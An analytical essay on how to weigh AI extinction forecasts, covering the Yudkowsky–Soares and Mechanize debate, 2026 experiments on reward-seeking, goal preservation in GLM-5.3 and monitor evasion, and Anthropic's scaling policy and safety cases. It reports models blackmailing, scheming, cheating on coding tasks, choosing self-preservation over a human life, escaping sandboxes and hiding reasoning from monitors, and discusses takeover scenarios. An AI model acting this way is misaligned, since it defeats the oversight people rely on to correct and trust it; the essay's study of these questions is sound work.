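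Some of Kauk's other results are harder to explain as simple repetition. More expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher estimates, from about 7% for the cheapest to 13% for the most expensive. Newer models' estimates were closer together but no higher. More capable models may assess the danger more accurately, or they may have absorbed more of what worried people have written. Kauk suggests training models without the published estimates to see whether their estimates are still 10%, which could help to distinguish between these explanations.

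### Why use such numbers at all

The best defence of these estimates is that somebody has to decide anyway. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares AI with the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart after its launch in January 1986. Engineers, including Roger Boisjoly, had warned against launching. They had no large set of trials to calculate the risk from, but NASA still had to choose between launching and waiting. Risk managers often have only rough, disputed probabilities drawn from experts' judgement, and *Big Bang, Low Bar* argues that there is no alternative to using them when doing nothing is also an option.

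Describing a probability in words is no safer than giving a number, because people can agree on a phrase without noticing that they mean different odds. In 1951 American intelligence analysts agreed to report a "serious possibility" that the Soviet bloc would invade Yugoslavia. When Sherman Kent, who led the work, asked his colleagues what odds they had in mind, their answers ranged from about 20% to 80%. Giving a number would at least have let others see what estimate they were being asked to accept or dispute.

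Narayanan and Kapoor could accept all this and still object to a government restricting people's freedom because of a figure nobody can justify. Their objection is strongest when the decision depends on which estimate is right, which is not always the case. In the earlier example, a research programme was worth its cost if the risk was above 1 in 8,000, and a long halt to AI development was worth its cost if the risk was above 1 in 80. The superforecasters' median of 0.38% is about 1 in 260, and the experts' 3% is about 1 in 33. An official could therefore fund the research without deciding which group to believe, but would have to choose between them before ordering the halt. Even the research would not satisfy everyone, since some superforecasters gave answers close to zero.

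## Looking for evidence before any catastrophe

An official who has to choose between the superforecasters' 0.38% and the AI experts' 3% can't wait until 2100 to see which group was right, but she can examine the premises behind the two figures. Anyone who expects AI to kill everyone must have beliefs about how AIs acquire their goals and how they behave once people can no longer stop them. Some of these beliefs imply predictions about existing models, which researchers can test safely.

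Aircraft makers bend a wing in a hangar until it snaps to learn about one way an aircraft could crash without crashing one. The test is useful because engineers know how hard the air pushes on a wing in flight, so they can compare that load with the one that broke it. Nobody can yet compare a laboratory test of an AI model with human extinction in this way. Sienicki and Sienicki therefore sort claims by their distance from direct evidence, starting with observed mechanisms, then plausible extrapolations from them, and finally existential outcomes.

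A Lawfare review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* calls the book's central thesis unproven because it depends on three open questions: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds the first superhuman system. Experiments with current models bear mainly on the first question, and the RAND team studied part of the second.

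### What one prediction is worth

Suppose an assessor gives a 20% chance to the premise that training leaves very capable AIs with goals their developers did not intend. Before an experiment, she predicts that as training goes on, a model will side more with whatever scores its answers and less with its developers. She thinks this result has a 60% chance if the premise is true and 20% if it is false. The likelihood ratio is 60/20, or 3. Her odds on the premise start at 1 to 4, so seeing the result should raise them to 3 to 4, a probability of about 43%.

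If the result doesn't appear, the ratio is 40/80, or one half, so her odds fall to 1 to 8, a probability of about 11%. If seeing a chatbot misbehave would make someone more confident in a theory, not seeing it must make them less confident, though perhaps only slightly.

Her estimate of the chance of extinction changes less than her confidence in the premise. If she thinks extinction has a 10% chance if the premise is true and a 1% chance if it is false, her overall estimate before the experiment is 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 1%, or 2.8%. The positive result raises it to about 4.9%, and the negative one lowers it to 2%. Even a proof of the premise would raise it only to 10%, because the rest of the argument would be as doubtful as before.

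These figures are invented, and people will disagree about the ratio. A sceptic may think the result is just as likely if the premise is false, in which case it should not change the sceptic's confidence in the premise. Both sides should write down their percentages before the experiment, because afterwards it is easy to believe they had expected the result all along.

### Alien drives or human ones

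Barnett and colleagues, who founded the AI company Mechanize, think Yudkowsky and Soares never expose their theory to this kind of risk. They say the two didn't foresee language models or how easily developers would get such capable systems to be friendly, and that after each surprise the two maintained that their theory had always allowed for it.

The book's online appendix does offer some evidence from existing models, listing six cases. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 blackmailed and schemed in tests, and several models chose to let a person die to preserve themselves in a scenario Anthropic invented. An earlier Claude regularly cheated on coding tasks. Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, made antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler". An update made ChatGPT flatter its users, and chatbots have drawn some users into delusion and suicide. Yudkowsky and Soares say that a theory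 of "alien drives" predicts cases like these, unlike the AI companies' theory that it is easy to make AIs nice.

Barnett and colleagues answer that people do all six, and that Hitler was human. They conclude that the list better fits a theory of "human drives", and add that such behaviour is rare in chatbots, as it is in people.

A likelihood ratio compares two theories, so both sides may be right here. Suppose cases like these have a 60% chance of appearing if AIs have alien drives, a 10% chance if AIs are easy to make nice, and a 60% chance if AIs pick up human faults from human writing. With these numbers, the list favours alien drives by six to one over niceness, which is the easier rival to beat and the one Yudkowsky and Soares chose. It doesn't favour alien drives over human faults at all.

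*Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, by S.K., is the fullest published reply to the essay, which it reproduces and answers passage by passage. S.K. thinks some of the behaviour really is alien, such as a version of ChatGPT that took on a personality obsessed with spirals and had its users post about them on Reddit. That may be right, but humans have founded religions on stranger beliefs, and neither side specified beforehand what would count as alien. S.K.'s argument about Grok is stronger. Barnett and colleagues dismiss strange behaviour under hostile prompts, arguing that future AIs need not operate among people trying to trip them up. But the "MechaHitler" episode followed an ordinary instruction from xAI not to shy away from politically incorrect claims, and nobody was attacking the system.

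S.K. also argues that it would be little comfort if AIs had human drives, because keeping them peaceful might be no easier than it would have been to keep Germans from supporting the Nazis. Similarly, a commenter on the forum copy of the essay by Barnett and colleagues argues that a single person who became superintelligent would also be dangerous, because that person's preferences would differ from everyone else's. This seems right, and it makes the dispute over whether AIs are "alien" less important than either side suggests. The argument for extinction needs AIs whose goals conflict with human survival, whatever the source of those goals. Still, many human-like AIs would presumably care about people, which is more hopeful than the book's picture.

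Another commenter disputes the credit that Yudkowsky's admirers give him for predicting how models would cheat, arguing that researchers knew about such failures before he was well known. In a 1998 experiment, researchers rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but forgot to penalise it for riding away, so it rode in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around its starting point. In a 2004 experiment, a Lego robot that was supposed to follow a track earned its reward by shuffling back and forth along one straight stretch. For an assessor, who predicted the failure matters less than the fact that it has turned up in bicycle simulators, toy robots and language models over almost thirty years, which is evidence for the premise.

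The dispute about examples reflects a deeper one about theory. Yudkowsky and Soares compare training to evolution, which selected people for having children but produced people who also want other things, such as ice cream. Barnett and colleagues say the comparison fails because evolution can change only the genome, which contains nothing that an animal learns in its lifetime. Gradient descent, the procedure that trains AI models, directly adjusts every connection in the network. They think this is more like raising a child, who will very probably consider lending at interest immoral if everyone around them does. A commenter replied that developers control those connections only through a simple scoring rule, which would fit easily into DNA, and that they often choose the rule by guesswork, which limits how much fine control over the network helps.

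People could test how well training predicts a model's behaviour. One of S.K.'s own footnotes contains some evidence for the other side. In an investigation of which chatbots encouraged users' delusions, Kimi K2 did so least, and its developers had trained it on checkable tasks and self-criticism instead of users' approval. If flattery depends that closely on what developers reward, training predicts behaviour rather well, as Barnett and colleagues claim. A stronger test would be to give both camps the training data and scoring rule for a new model and ask them to forecast its behaviour in a list of unusual situations.

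### When an AI could win

Yudkowsky and Soares have a reply they could still make after almost any result of that test. In *A Closer Look at Before and After*, on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they say that developers must align an AI before it is powerful enough to kill them, and that the alignment must still hold afterward, when conditions are different. They argue that nobody can thoroughly test a method "in the real conditions that matter", however empirical the work on weaker systems feels. *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, from the same website, gives an analogy. Early humans on the savannah would have seemed to care about healthy food, but their descendants invented Oreos, which showed that something else had led early humans to eat healthy meals.

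The reply explains why Yudkowsky and Soares treat good and bad behaviour so differently. Suppose a chatbot behaves well in some new situation 99% of the time if its goals are good and 95% of the time if they are bad, because its developers trained it to behave well in either case. Good behaviour then multiplies the odds that its goals are bad by 95/99, or about 0.96, so it is very weak evidence of good goals. A lapse multiplies those odds by 5, so it is reasonable to give a lapse much more weight.

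But small updates add up. A hundred friendly conversations, if independent, would cut the odds that an AI has bad goals to about one sixtieth of their starting value. Barnett and colleagues point out that millions of people talk to AIs every day, in situations that never appeared in the training data. This good behaviour could be strong evidence or almost none, depending on whether the situations vary in the right way. The AI could not have overpowered humanity in any of them, so an AI that behaves well only until it can win would have behaved well in all of them.

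S.K. similarly argues that no existing model could keep running without people, so a model would gain nothing by destroying them, and one that knows it can't escape may not try. S.K. adds that the best models can probably also tell when someone is testing them.

A discussion in *A non-review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* contains a good answer. One participant grants that the conditions before and after are different, but says they may be similar in the respects that matter, just as a machine built in America usually works in Australia. The participant argues that the book's case is too abstract to show that the change in conditions is dangerous for alignment. This is fair up to a point, although an American hairdryer may burn out in an Australian socket because the voltage is about twice as high. Someone who knew only that Australia was "different" couldn't have predicted that.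 The book's defenders can at least name the difference they worry about, which is that an AI able to win has something to gain from turning on people and a weaker one mostly doesn't. They can't show how much that difference would change an AI's behaviour.

Barnett and colleagues deny that a single line will divide powerless AIs from those that could take over the world. They expect a long range in between, and they put Microsoft somewhere in the middle of it, because nobody could easily switch the company off but it couldn't wipe out humanity either. They argue that developers will see problems and correct them as AIs pass through this range, as they did between GPT-1 and GPT-5. But part of that improvement came from greater ability, since GPT-1 could barely follow an instruction whatever its goals. Kovarik and colleagues raise another difficulty. A developer who keeps adjusting a model according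 to people's reactions is in effect training it to win approval over the long run, and a powerful AI might pursue approval in ways nobody wanted.

The long middle range helps only if AIs with bad goals act on them while people can still notice and respond, and a patient AI would wait. *Preparing for a warning shot*, a forum post, gives some reasons to expect impatience. Developers retrain and replace their models often, so a model that expected to lose its goals soon might make a clumsy attempt to achieve them while it still could. AIs' abilities are also very uneven, so one that is very good at breaking into computers might be poor at judging whether the rest of its plan would work.

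### What each side should expect next

Yudkowsky and Soares already claim one successful prediction. They write that Musk's plan to make Grok "truth-seeking" misfired soon after they finished the book because, as they had argued, nobody knows how to engineer exact desires into an AI. So they do make some predictions about existing systems. But Barnett and colleagues also expect new models to have faults that developers must patch, so the misfire is evidence against Musk's plan but not against their view.

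The two sides disagree more about what patching a model achieves. S.K. quotes Yudkowsky as saying that AI companies may well bring chatbot-induced psychosis under control, with techniques that "push the weirdness further from view". Barnett and colleagues think patches make models safer. Yudkowsky and Soares say in *Will there be warning shots?* that a superintelligence would give no warning, so any disaster that alerts people will almost certainly come from a much weaker AI.

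| What to watch | Yudkowsky and Soares | Barnett and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday use | Mostly helpful, with a steady supply of strange failures | Mostly helpful, with failures that developers reduce over time |
| A fault that developers have trained away | It returns in situations they did not train on | The correction largely carries over |
| AIs that can sometimes resist control | Accidents from clumsy systems and little sign of trouble from the most capable | Visible problems that people can fix in time |
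| AIs that could defeat everyone | Human extinction | Safe behaviour, thanks to earlier corrections |

The second row is the easiest to test. Suppose a model cheats on 20% of coding tasks and 20% of accounting tasks, and its developers train it not to cheat using only coding tasks. If cheating falls to 2% on both, the correction has carried over. If it falls only on the coding tasks, the developers have just hidden the problem where they looked. This experiment can't reproduce a situation in which the AI could win, but if corrections regularly failed to carry over from coding to accounting, it would be rash to expect them to carry over to such a situation.

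The third row shows that either side could easily claim the same event as support. Yudkowsky and Soares can call the escapes that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in the summer of 2026 a warning from weak AIs, while Barnett and colleagues can call them middle-range problems that people noticed and can now fix. The escapes do weaken the essay's reassurance that people rarely catch AIs doing anything of the kind, although breaking out of a test is far less serious than plotting to kill everyone.

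Barnett and colleagues should therefore make a prediction too. If they count every discovered fault as proof that iteration works, only a catastrophe could show that it doesn't. They could say, for instance, how many generations of models would have to keep breaking out of tests before they changed their minds. Yudkowsky and Soares could say how long corrections would have to keep working in new situations before they became less worried.

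Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *Won't there be early warnings researchers can use to identify problems?* that noticing a problem isn't enough to fix it. One of their examples is the Titan, a tourist submersible that imploded in 2023, killing all five people aboard. The remedy there was obvious, because the company could have stopped diving. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a worse case, in which a young AI regularly tells its developers that it will betray them when it grows up, and the developers train it to stop saying so.

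### Why a mathematical model may not settle it

Experiments on an AI that could defeat humanity are too dangerous, so Kovarik and colleagues turned to theory. Their hypothesis about goals pursued to the extreme extends Goodhart's law, a rule of thumb from economics that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. For example, a teacher judged only on exam results may stop teaching anything that isn't on the exam.

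The last of the four steps in the argument they examine is that restrictions won't hold a sufficiently powerful AI. They illustrate this step with a robot whose owners draw a chalk circle around it and tell it to stay inside. The robot could persuade a person to act for it, build a helper out of its own parts or rub out the chalk. It might also discover a way to manipulate people that nobody had thought of.

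As in the dispute over Alice's rocket, a model has to include whatever the argument depends on to be useful, but including it isn't enough. A model in which the Moon moves may still be useless if it treats the Moon as a point, since nobody could use it to tell a landing from a near miss. We can therefore use the conditions that Kovarik and colleagues set to rule models out, but not to show that a model is good.

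Each step of the argument for extinction yields one condition, and some familiar environments fail it.

| Step in the argument | What a model must allow | An environment that fails |
|---|---|---|
| People can't specify their values exactly | "Human" and "harm" are not ready-made labels | One in which the AI's two actions are called "help" and "harm" |
| A badly specified goal leads an AI to disrupt its surroundings | The AI can alter or dismantle almost anything | Gather Town, a virtual meeting place full of inert objects |
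| People depend on those surroundings | Some outcome represents human extinction | A perfect simulation of a distant region of space without people |
| A powerful AI can get around restrictions | There is at least one way around them, such as copying itself | A model of the Earth built in the game Minecraft |

Whoever builds such a model must also have at least tried to make it realistic. Chess, for example, is a poor model of war between medieval kingdoms. For a rigorous answer, experts must also be able to solve the model, as they have solved some forms of poker.

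That is hard to combine with the other conditions, because a world in which an AI can dismantle nearly everything has vastly more possible moves than a card game. Experts could not solve any of the environments that Kovarik and colleagues describe as meeting most of the other conditions. These examples are not a proof, though, and they say only that it "seems possible" that any model meeting all the conditions would have to be highly complex. Experts also learn to solve new problems. For example, the two-player form of poker that Kovarik and colleagues cite had no solution until 2015.

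Even if nobody can solve a model, researchers can still learn from it by running AI agents in it and observing what they do. Splitting the question into simpler parts, as Kovarik and colleagues suggest, could also help. For example, theorists might work out when an agent in a very simple world gains by copying itself to escape a restriction. That world need not include humans, and the answer would bear only on the fourth step of the argument. Combining the answers would be harder, since a change in one step may alter the others. The hypothesis also concerns an AI with unlimited power to pursue its goal. If such power is unattainable, the hypothesis could be true without anyone dying as a result.

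### Three experiments from 2026

Researchers can also split up the problem by experimenting on real models. In July 2026, researchers from OpenAI and Apollo Research, a laboratory that tests AI systems for deception, published an experiment very like the one in the worked example. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark et al., 2026) tests whether reinforcement learning, in which a grader scores a model's attempts and the scores shape its later behaviour, trains a model to aim for whatever its grader rewards. A well-behaved model usually satisfies both its grader and its developers, so ordinary observation can't show which of the two its behaviour is aimed at. To separate them, the researchers took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run and taught each version that its grader would reward one behaviour while its users or developers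 wanted another. Later versions were more likely to choose the behaviour they had been taught the grader would reward.

This supports the premise that developers don't get the goals they intend, but it fits the rest of Yudkowsky and Soares's account less well. They say that a mature AI's preferences will be practically impossible to predict, but it was easy to predict that a model rewarded for pleasing a grader would learn to please graders. In that sense, the developers got what they trained for, as Barnett and colleagues would expect. The run also included no safety training, so the models that OpenAI releases may behave differently. And the experiment doesn't show whether a model that seeks high scores would ever harm people to get them.

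A commenter under the forum copy of the Mechanize essay complains that critics demand experiments and then dismiss each result because the setup was artificial. Højmark and colleagues' experiment is artificial, since they planted the beliefs themselves, but otherwise nobody could have known whose wishes the model was following. The artificial setup is a reason for caution about how often models behave this way in ordinary use, but it gives much less reason to doubt that they can.

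The second finding bears on whether an AI might behave well during training in order to keep its goals. If AIs can reason this way, Yudkowsky and Soares's warning about behaviour before and after is much more worrying. In October 2026, Apollo Research reported in *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* that GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, occasionally does something close to this. Without prompting, it reasoned about how its actions in training would shape future models. It seemed to be protecting goals it believed its developers wanted, but Apollo warned that the same reasoning could preserve bad goals.

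This result makes it harder to maintain, at least for GLM-5.3, that models consider protecting their goals from training only when researchers lead them to. It doesn't show that GLM-5.3 has bad goals, and what Apollo saw is mild evidence that it doesn't. The model also reasoned this way only "occasionally". For its goals to survive a long period of training, it would have to protect them fairly reliably, and it could reason about how to do that and still fail.

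The third result concerns whether people will notice problems while they can still fix them. The UK government's AI Security Institute told models to escape from weak simulated sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments) while a monitor watched for attempts. Its December 2026 report, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, found that when the monitor could see only the models' actions, recent models evaded it more often than earlier ones. Recent models also increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning, and can better control what their written reasoning reveals when asked to.

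Barnett and colleagues' case for gradual correction depends on developers seeing what goes wrong, so this trend counts against it. However, the institute told the models to escape, so the test measured their ability to escape, not their inclination. Sienicki and Sienicki draw the same distinction and add that detection is timely only if people can still respond effectively. The trend would also make findings like Apollo's harder to obtain, since researchers can read a model's reasoning only while the model writes it down.

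Each of the three results makes some premise of the extinction argument more likely, though none shows an AI that wants people dead or could kill them. An assessor should hesitate to multiply the three likelihood ratios together, because researchers tend to look for misbehaviour, and a model that ignored its grader would have made a less interesting paper. She would want to know how many similar experiments found nothing.

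### Whether science can keep up

Ajeya Cotra of METR, an organisation that tests AI models, thinks results like these will accumulate too slowly if scientists apply their usual standards. In *Science and speculation*, Cotra (2026) compares science to a court. Judges exclude rumours, even though some are good evidence, because admitting them would lead to worse mistakes. Scientists likewise insist on peer review and reproducible results, to establish facts so firmly that people who started with very different opinions all have to accept them.

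Slow standards of evidence can delay agreement on a correct prediction. Svante Arrhenius first estimated how much human emissions of carbon dioxide would warm the Earth in 1896, and Cotra estimates that scientists took about eighty years to reach anything like a consensus. Arrhenius was speculating, and he was right to expect warming. He is easy to pick out in hindsight, but other people also speculated in 1896, and nobody then could have known which of them to believe just from how far-sighted they seemed. The example shows a drawback of slow standards, but it doesn't show that faster ones would have picked out the right person.

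Cotra largely accepts this. She is very worried about extinction, but compared with most people who share that worry, she has more sympathy for Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that extinction forecasts are too unreliable for policy. She expects that if governments acted more readily on speculation, they would be more likely to ban vaccines than to write careful rules for AI. She still thinks that in the case of AI these conservative norms "have a serious chance of getting us killed".

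Her best illustration is a trial that her own organisation ran. METR randomly allowed or forbade programmers to use AI tools on particular tasks, and found that the tools of early 2025 seemed to make them a little slower. When researchers tried to repeat the trial with tools from late 2025, programmers were so reluctant to do their normal work without AI that they dropped out or changed which tasks they worked on. The first result was out of date within months, and the standard method for replacing it no longer worked. The programmers' reluctance suggests that they found the newer tools useful, but it doesn't show how much faster the tools made them.

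Extinction research faces the same problem, because a developer may have released several successors to a model by the time a laboratory confirms a finding about it. Researchers could make their tests easy to repeat, so that they can run them on each new model within days and track the trend. Højmark and colleagues' design compares versions of one model and can be applied again to the next.

Cotra doesn't think the project is hopeless. Ten or fifteen years ago, people argued about whether anyone would build AI agents, connect them to the internet or let them run without a person approving each step. People have since done all three. There are also thousands of public examples of agents lying, cheating and working around safeguards, and so few settled results that, as she puts it, "The scientific fruit is on the floor." She doubts that the evidence will ever be as strong as the evidence that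 tobacco causes lung cancer, but thinks scientists have a chance of agreeing on enough to justify serious technical standards in time.

In her view, rapid progress may even help, because AI could speed up the research and the arguments too. That seems more plausible for some premises than for others. Faster research could soon show whether corrections carry over from one kind of task to another. But researchers could not safely test what an AI does when it is able to defeat everyone, and if they relied on AIs to study that question, they would have to trust the systems whose motives were in doubt.

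## Acting when the claim is neither proved nor refuted

Companies keep training models while researchers argue about extinction, so a government that waits for the argument to end has in effect decided to let the training continue. Regulators have often had to make decisions about chemicals and medicines before the evidence was settled, and the rule they argue about most is the precautionary principle.

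### The precautionary principle

In its weak form, the precautionary principle only rules out one reason for delay. At Rio de Janeiro in 1992, governments agreed that where serious or irreversible damage threatens, "lack of full scientific certainty" is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against it. The agreement was about the environment, but the idea applies easily to AI. A minister couldn't refuse to fund safety research just because nobody has shown conclusively that AI could kill everyone, though she could still refuse if the research cost too much for what it achieved.

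The strong form of the precautionary principle puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes a potentially harmful activity, not on the public. A group of scientists, lawyers and campaigners took this position in 1998 at a meeting at Wingspread, a conference centre in Wisconsin. The strictest versions forbid the activity until its proponents have shown that it is safe. The *Statement on Superintelligence* applies this idea to a single technology.

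The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that a strict precautionary principle forbids every option, including the precautions. A regulator who keeps a new drug off the market until she is sure it is safe protects some people from side effects but leaves others to die of the disease. She can't prove either course harmless, so the principle rules out both. Sunstein thinks people find the principle helpful only because they notice some dangers and overlook others. The principle would also forbid a halt to AI development, because nobody can prove that a halt wouldn't delay medical treatments or hand the lead to a less careful government.

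This objection defeats a rule that treats all harms alike, but hardly anyone thinks a delayed medicine is as bad as extinction. Sunstein has defended a narrower principle for catastrophes. In 2006 the philosopher Stephen Gardiner, borrowing from John Rawls, set out three conditions under which it is reasonable to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. People must be unable to put reliable probabilities on the outcomes, care relatively little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees, and face outcomes they could hardly accept under the other options. Gardiner adds that the outcomes must be realistic, which excludes cases like Pascal's mugger.

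People clearly could hardly accept extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor oppose most restrictions, but they unintentionally help to meet the condition about probabilities by arguing that nobody has reliable ones. The RAND team tried to find out whether extinction by AI is realistic, and their results on pathogens and gases make it hard to dismiss. The condition about gains is where Vermeer disagrees with supporters of a halt.

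### RAND's case against a halt

Vermeer argues that the possibility of extinction doesn't mean people should shut AI development down. Shutting it down, he says, "makes sense only if people don't care much about the benefits of AI". People care a great deal about those benefits, and he doesn't think they should give them up to avoid a catastrophe that is possible but "highly uncertain".

That is close to Gardiner's condition, but it leaves out the comparison between the benefits of AI and survival. Someone can care a great deal about the benefits and still care more about staying alive. To show that the benefits are worth the risk, Vermeer would need to say roughly how large the risk is, but his team gave no probability, and a highly uncertain risk isn't necessarily a small one.

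Vermeer also writes as if a halt would mean giving up AI altogether. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposes a narrower halt that would stop dangerous advances but let people keep using today's safe AI applications. People would lose only the benefits of models that nobody has built yet, and only until developers could build them safely. That loss could still last for decades, and it could be very large if those models would have cured common cancers. The agreement would also have to bind every country able to train such models, because a halt that some of them ignored might make things worse. Vermeer may therefore be right to reject a halt, but he would need to argue from how much people would lose and how likely the halt is to work, not just from how much people like AI.

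### Acting on "cannot rule out"

AI companies mostly follow a less drastic rule, which doesn't require proof that a model is dangerous. A company names an ability that would make a model dangerous, tests for it, and tightens its safeguards once the tests can no longer show that the model lacks it.

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it adopted a stricter safety standard as a precaution, although it had not determined whether the model needed it. The concern was that the model could significantly help people with basic scientific training obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports that Claude Opus 4 did clearly better than its predecessor in the relevant tests, and that some outside testers said it behaved differently from any model they had tried. Anthropic therefore "could not rule out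 the need" for the stricter standard.

The new safeguards included separate AI models that read users' requests and Claude's answers and blocked a narrow range of information, at first only about biological weapons. To make the model harder to steal, Anthropic limited how much data could leave its systems and required two people to authorise certain actions. It reserved the right to withdraw the safeguards if it later found the model was below the threshold. OpenAI did something similar two months later with ChatGPT Agent, although it said it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

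At the time, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* let the company use its ordinary safeguards only for models "sufficiently far away" from its thresholds, so the company had to show that a model was at a safe distance. A maker of generic drugs similarly has to show that its copy is close enough to the original, but drug regulators set a numerical margin, while "sufficiently far away" specifies no number.

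The argument for the rule is that one possible mistake is much worse than the other. An unnecessary safeguard blocks some legitimate questions from biologists and adds what Anthropic calls moderate computing costs, but a model without a necessary safeguard might help somebody start an epidemic. Tests also take longer to interpret as models approach a threshold, so a company that waited for a clear result before adding safeguards would have to delay the release or release the model without them.

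But the company decides what counts as ruling something out, and a bad test is the easiest way to rule out a danger, so outsiders need to know the tests and the passing score. A forum post, *anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, complains that they lacked this information in May 2025. Anthropic announced then that it had ruled out the need for the next level of safeguards, ASL-4, in Claude Opus 4, but it hadn't publicly defined that level. It had promised in 2023 to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. It dropped the promise in a policy revision two months before the announcement, on the ground that dangerous abilities don't arrive in neat levels. That may be true, but outsiders couldn't check whether a model needed a standard that the company hadn't published.

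The rule can also become much more demanding when the danger is extinction. RAND couldn't rule out an engineered pandemic that kills everyone, and a developer with a much more capable model probably couldn't either. The rule would still be easy to follow if filters and locks were enough to contain the danger. But if the only adequate safeguard were not to build the model, "cannot rule out" would become the strict precautionary principle, with all the difficulties Sunstein identified.

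### The policy since 2026

Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the original committed the company to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. The version Anthropic listed as current on 2 December, its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), took effect on 8 July. It separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and says of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

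Anthropic argues that the danger depends on what every developer does. If one paused and the others didn't, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its chance to do safety research. In terms of the earlier calculation, Anthropic is saying that a pause by one company removes very little of the risk and might add to it. That could be right, but every company in a race can make the same argument, and Anthropic concedes that the situation it describes "has not yet arisen". The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that the rewrite broke promises on which many people had based important decisions.

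Anthropic's policy still includes commitments to delay in two cases. If Anthropic has a sufficiently powerful model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If all its competitors can make such arguments, it will delay until it does at least as well as they do. The policy includes no such commitment for a close race in which some competitors are careless, which is the case that most worries people who fear extinction, though Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too.

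The safeguards from May 2025 are still in place. Anthropic now promises to maintain or improve them, though it never had to prove that Claude Opus 4 needed them.

### A threshold met by expectation

On 10 November 2026, Anthropic told the US securities regulator that it had met another threshold in the policy, for AI that dramatically speeds up AI research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company based this judgment on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models.

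The threshold matters for extinction because it concerns how much time people will have to find and fix other dangers. Anthropic considers the threshold met if it can "observe or expect" progress at twice the normal rate, AI's own contribution to research plausibly explains much of the increase, and the trend seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration. At twice the normal rate, two years of progress would happen in one. If computing power and better methods together normally make training nine times as effective each year, they would make it 81 times as effective in a year at the doubled rate.

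Anthropic has a good reason to count expectations, because much of the evidence, according to its filing, comes from "lagging indicators". By the time a benchmark shows that progress has sped up, the research that caused it is already over. In an earlier version, from 2 November, the company admitted that it had noticed a significant acceleration only after it had happened.

Waiting for observations wouldn't have given a clear answer either. In its August risk report, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR, which reviewed the relevant section with access to the unredacted text, calculated that the company's own figures implied a factor of 1.97, and no measurement of AI progress is precise enough to distinguish that from 2. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations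 leaned towards thinking it hadn't.

However, an expectation is harder to check than figures about the past, which METR could at least examine. The filing gives no size or date for the expected acceleration and doesn't name the models expected to cause it. Anthropic's redactions also forced METR to leave out forecasts for future models. Zinner concludes that readers have the determination but too little of the evidence behind it. If a company can meet a threshold because of what it expects, it can also avoid meeting it by expecting less, and outsiders would find that just as hard to challenge.

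Meeting the threshold doesn't require Anthropic to stop anything. It plans to log all critical AI development and use AI to search the logs for suspicious behaviour by its staff and its models. It also plans ambitious security research, tests of its models' alignment and an outside review of its findings. But the policy's firmest requirement for an outside review applies to reports about models that cross the threshold, and the day before the filing, Anthropic had said that its newest released model didn't seem to have crossed it. The company says it is still "evaluating the implications", though a threshold is most useful when everybody knows beforehand what crossing it will lead to.

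### Safety cases

The "strong argument" that Anthropic asks developers for is something like a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use. Safety cases became a legal requirement for British offshore oil and gas platforms after a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. The operator has to explain to the regulator what could go wrong on its platform and why its precautions are adequate. Following a list of rules isn't enough, since the list may leave out what is unusual about that platform.

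The writer of a safety case starts with one claim, such as "Using this model in our offices for six months will not cause a catastrophe", and divides it into smaller claims until evidence can support each one. In a 2024 paper, Joshua Clymer and colleagues described four kinds of argument. A developer could argue that the model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that safeguards could stop it even if it tried, that it is trustworthy enough not to try, or, when AI systems are better judges than people, that credible AI advisers say it is safe.

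This puts the burden on the party with the most information and shows a critic which step to attack. It can also become mere paperwork. In 2006 a British Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that it was full of errors. He also found that the people preparing it had assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for thirty years, and had looked for evidence to support that conclusion.

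An argument from inability is the easiest to make. Testers give a model the hardest parts of a dangerous task, and if it fails even with expert help, it probably can't do the whole task alone. For extinction, a developer could try to show that its model lacks one of the four capabilities that RAND considered necessary. Which capability is missing matters, because an AI that had already released the gases would not need to survive without people to cause extinction. The argument is likely to weaken with each new model. Anthropic expects the first cases about sabotage by AI to rely heavily on what models can't do, and later ones to need evidence about monitoring and the models' inclinations.

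That later evidence is much harder to get. A developer can tell a model to attempt sabotage and count how often the safeguards catch it, but the UK's AI Security Institute found that recent models evade a monitor more often when the monitor can see only their actions. Evidence that a model is trustworthy comes from situations in which it couldn't have defeated everyone. A developer that relies on AI advisers first needs a safety case for the advisers. Anthropic acknowledges that AI systems may soon do much of the research behind a risk assessment and be able to manipulate it. The company wants very high standards of evidence at that point, including careful analysis of whether much of the key evidence is suspect.

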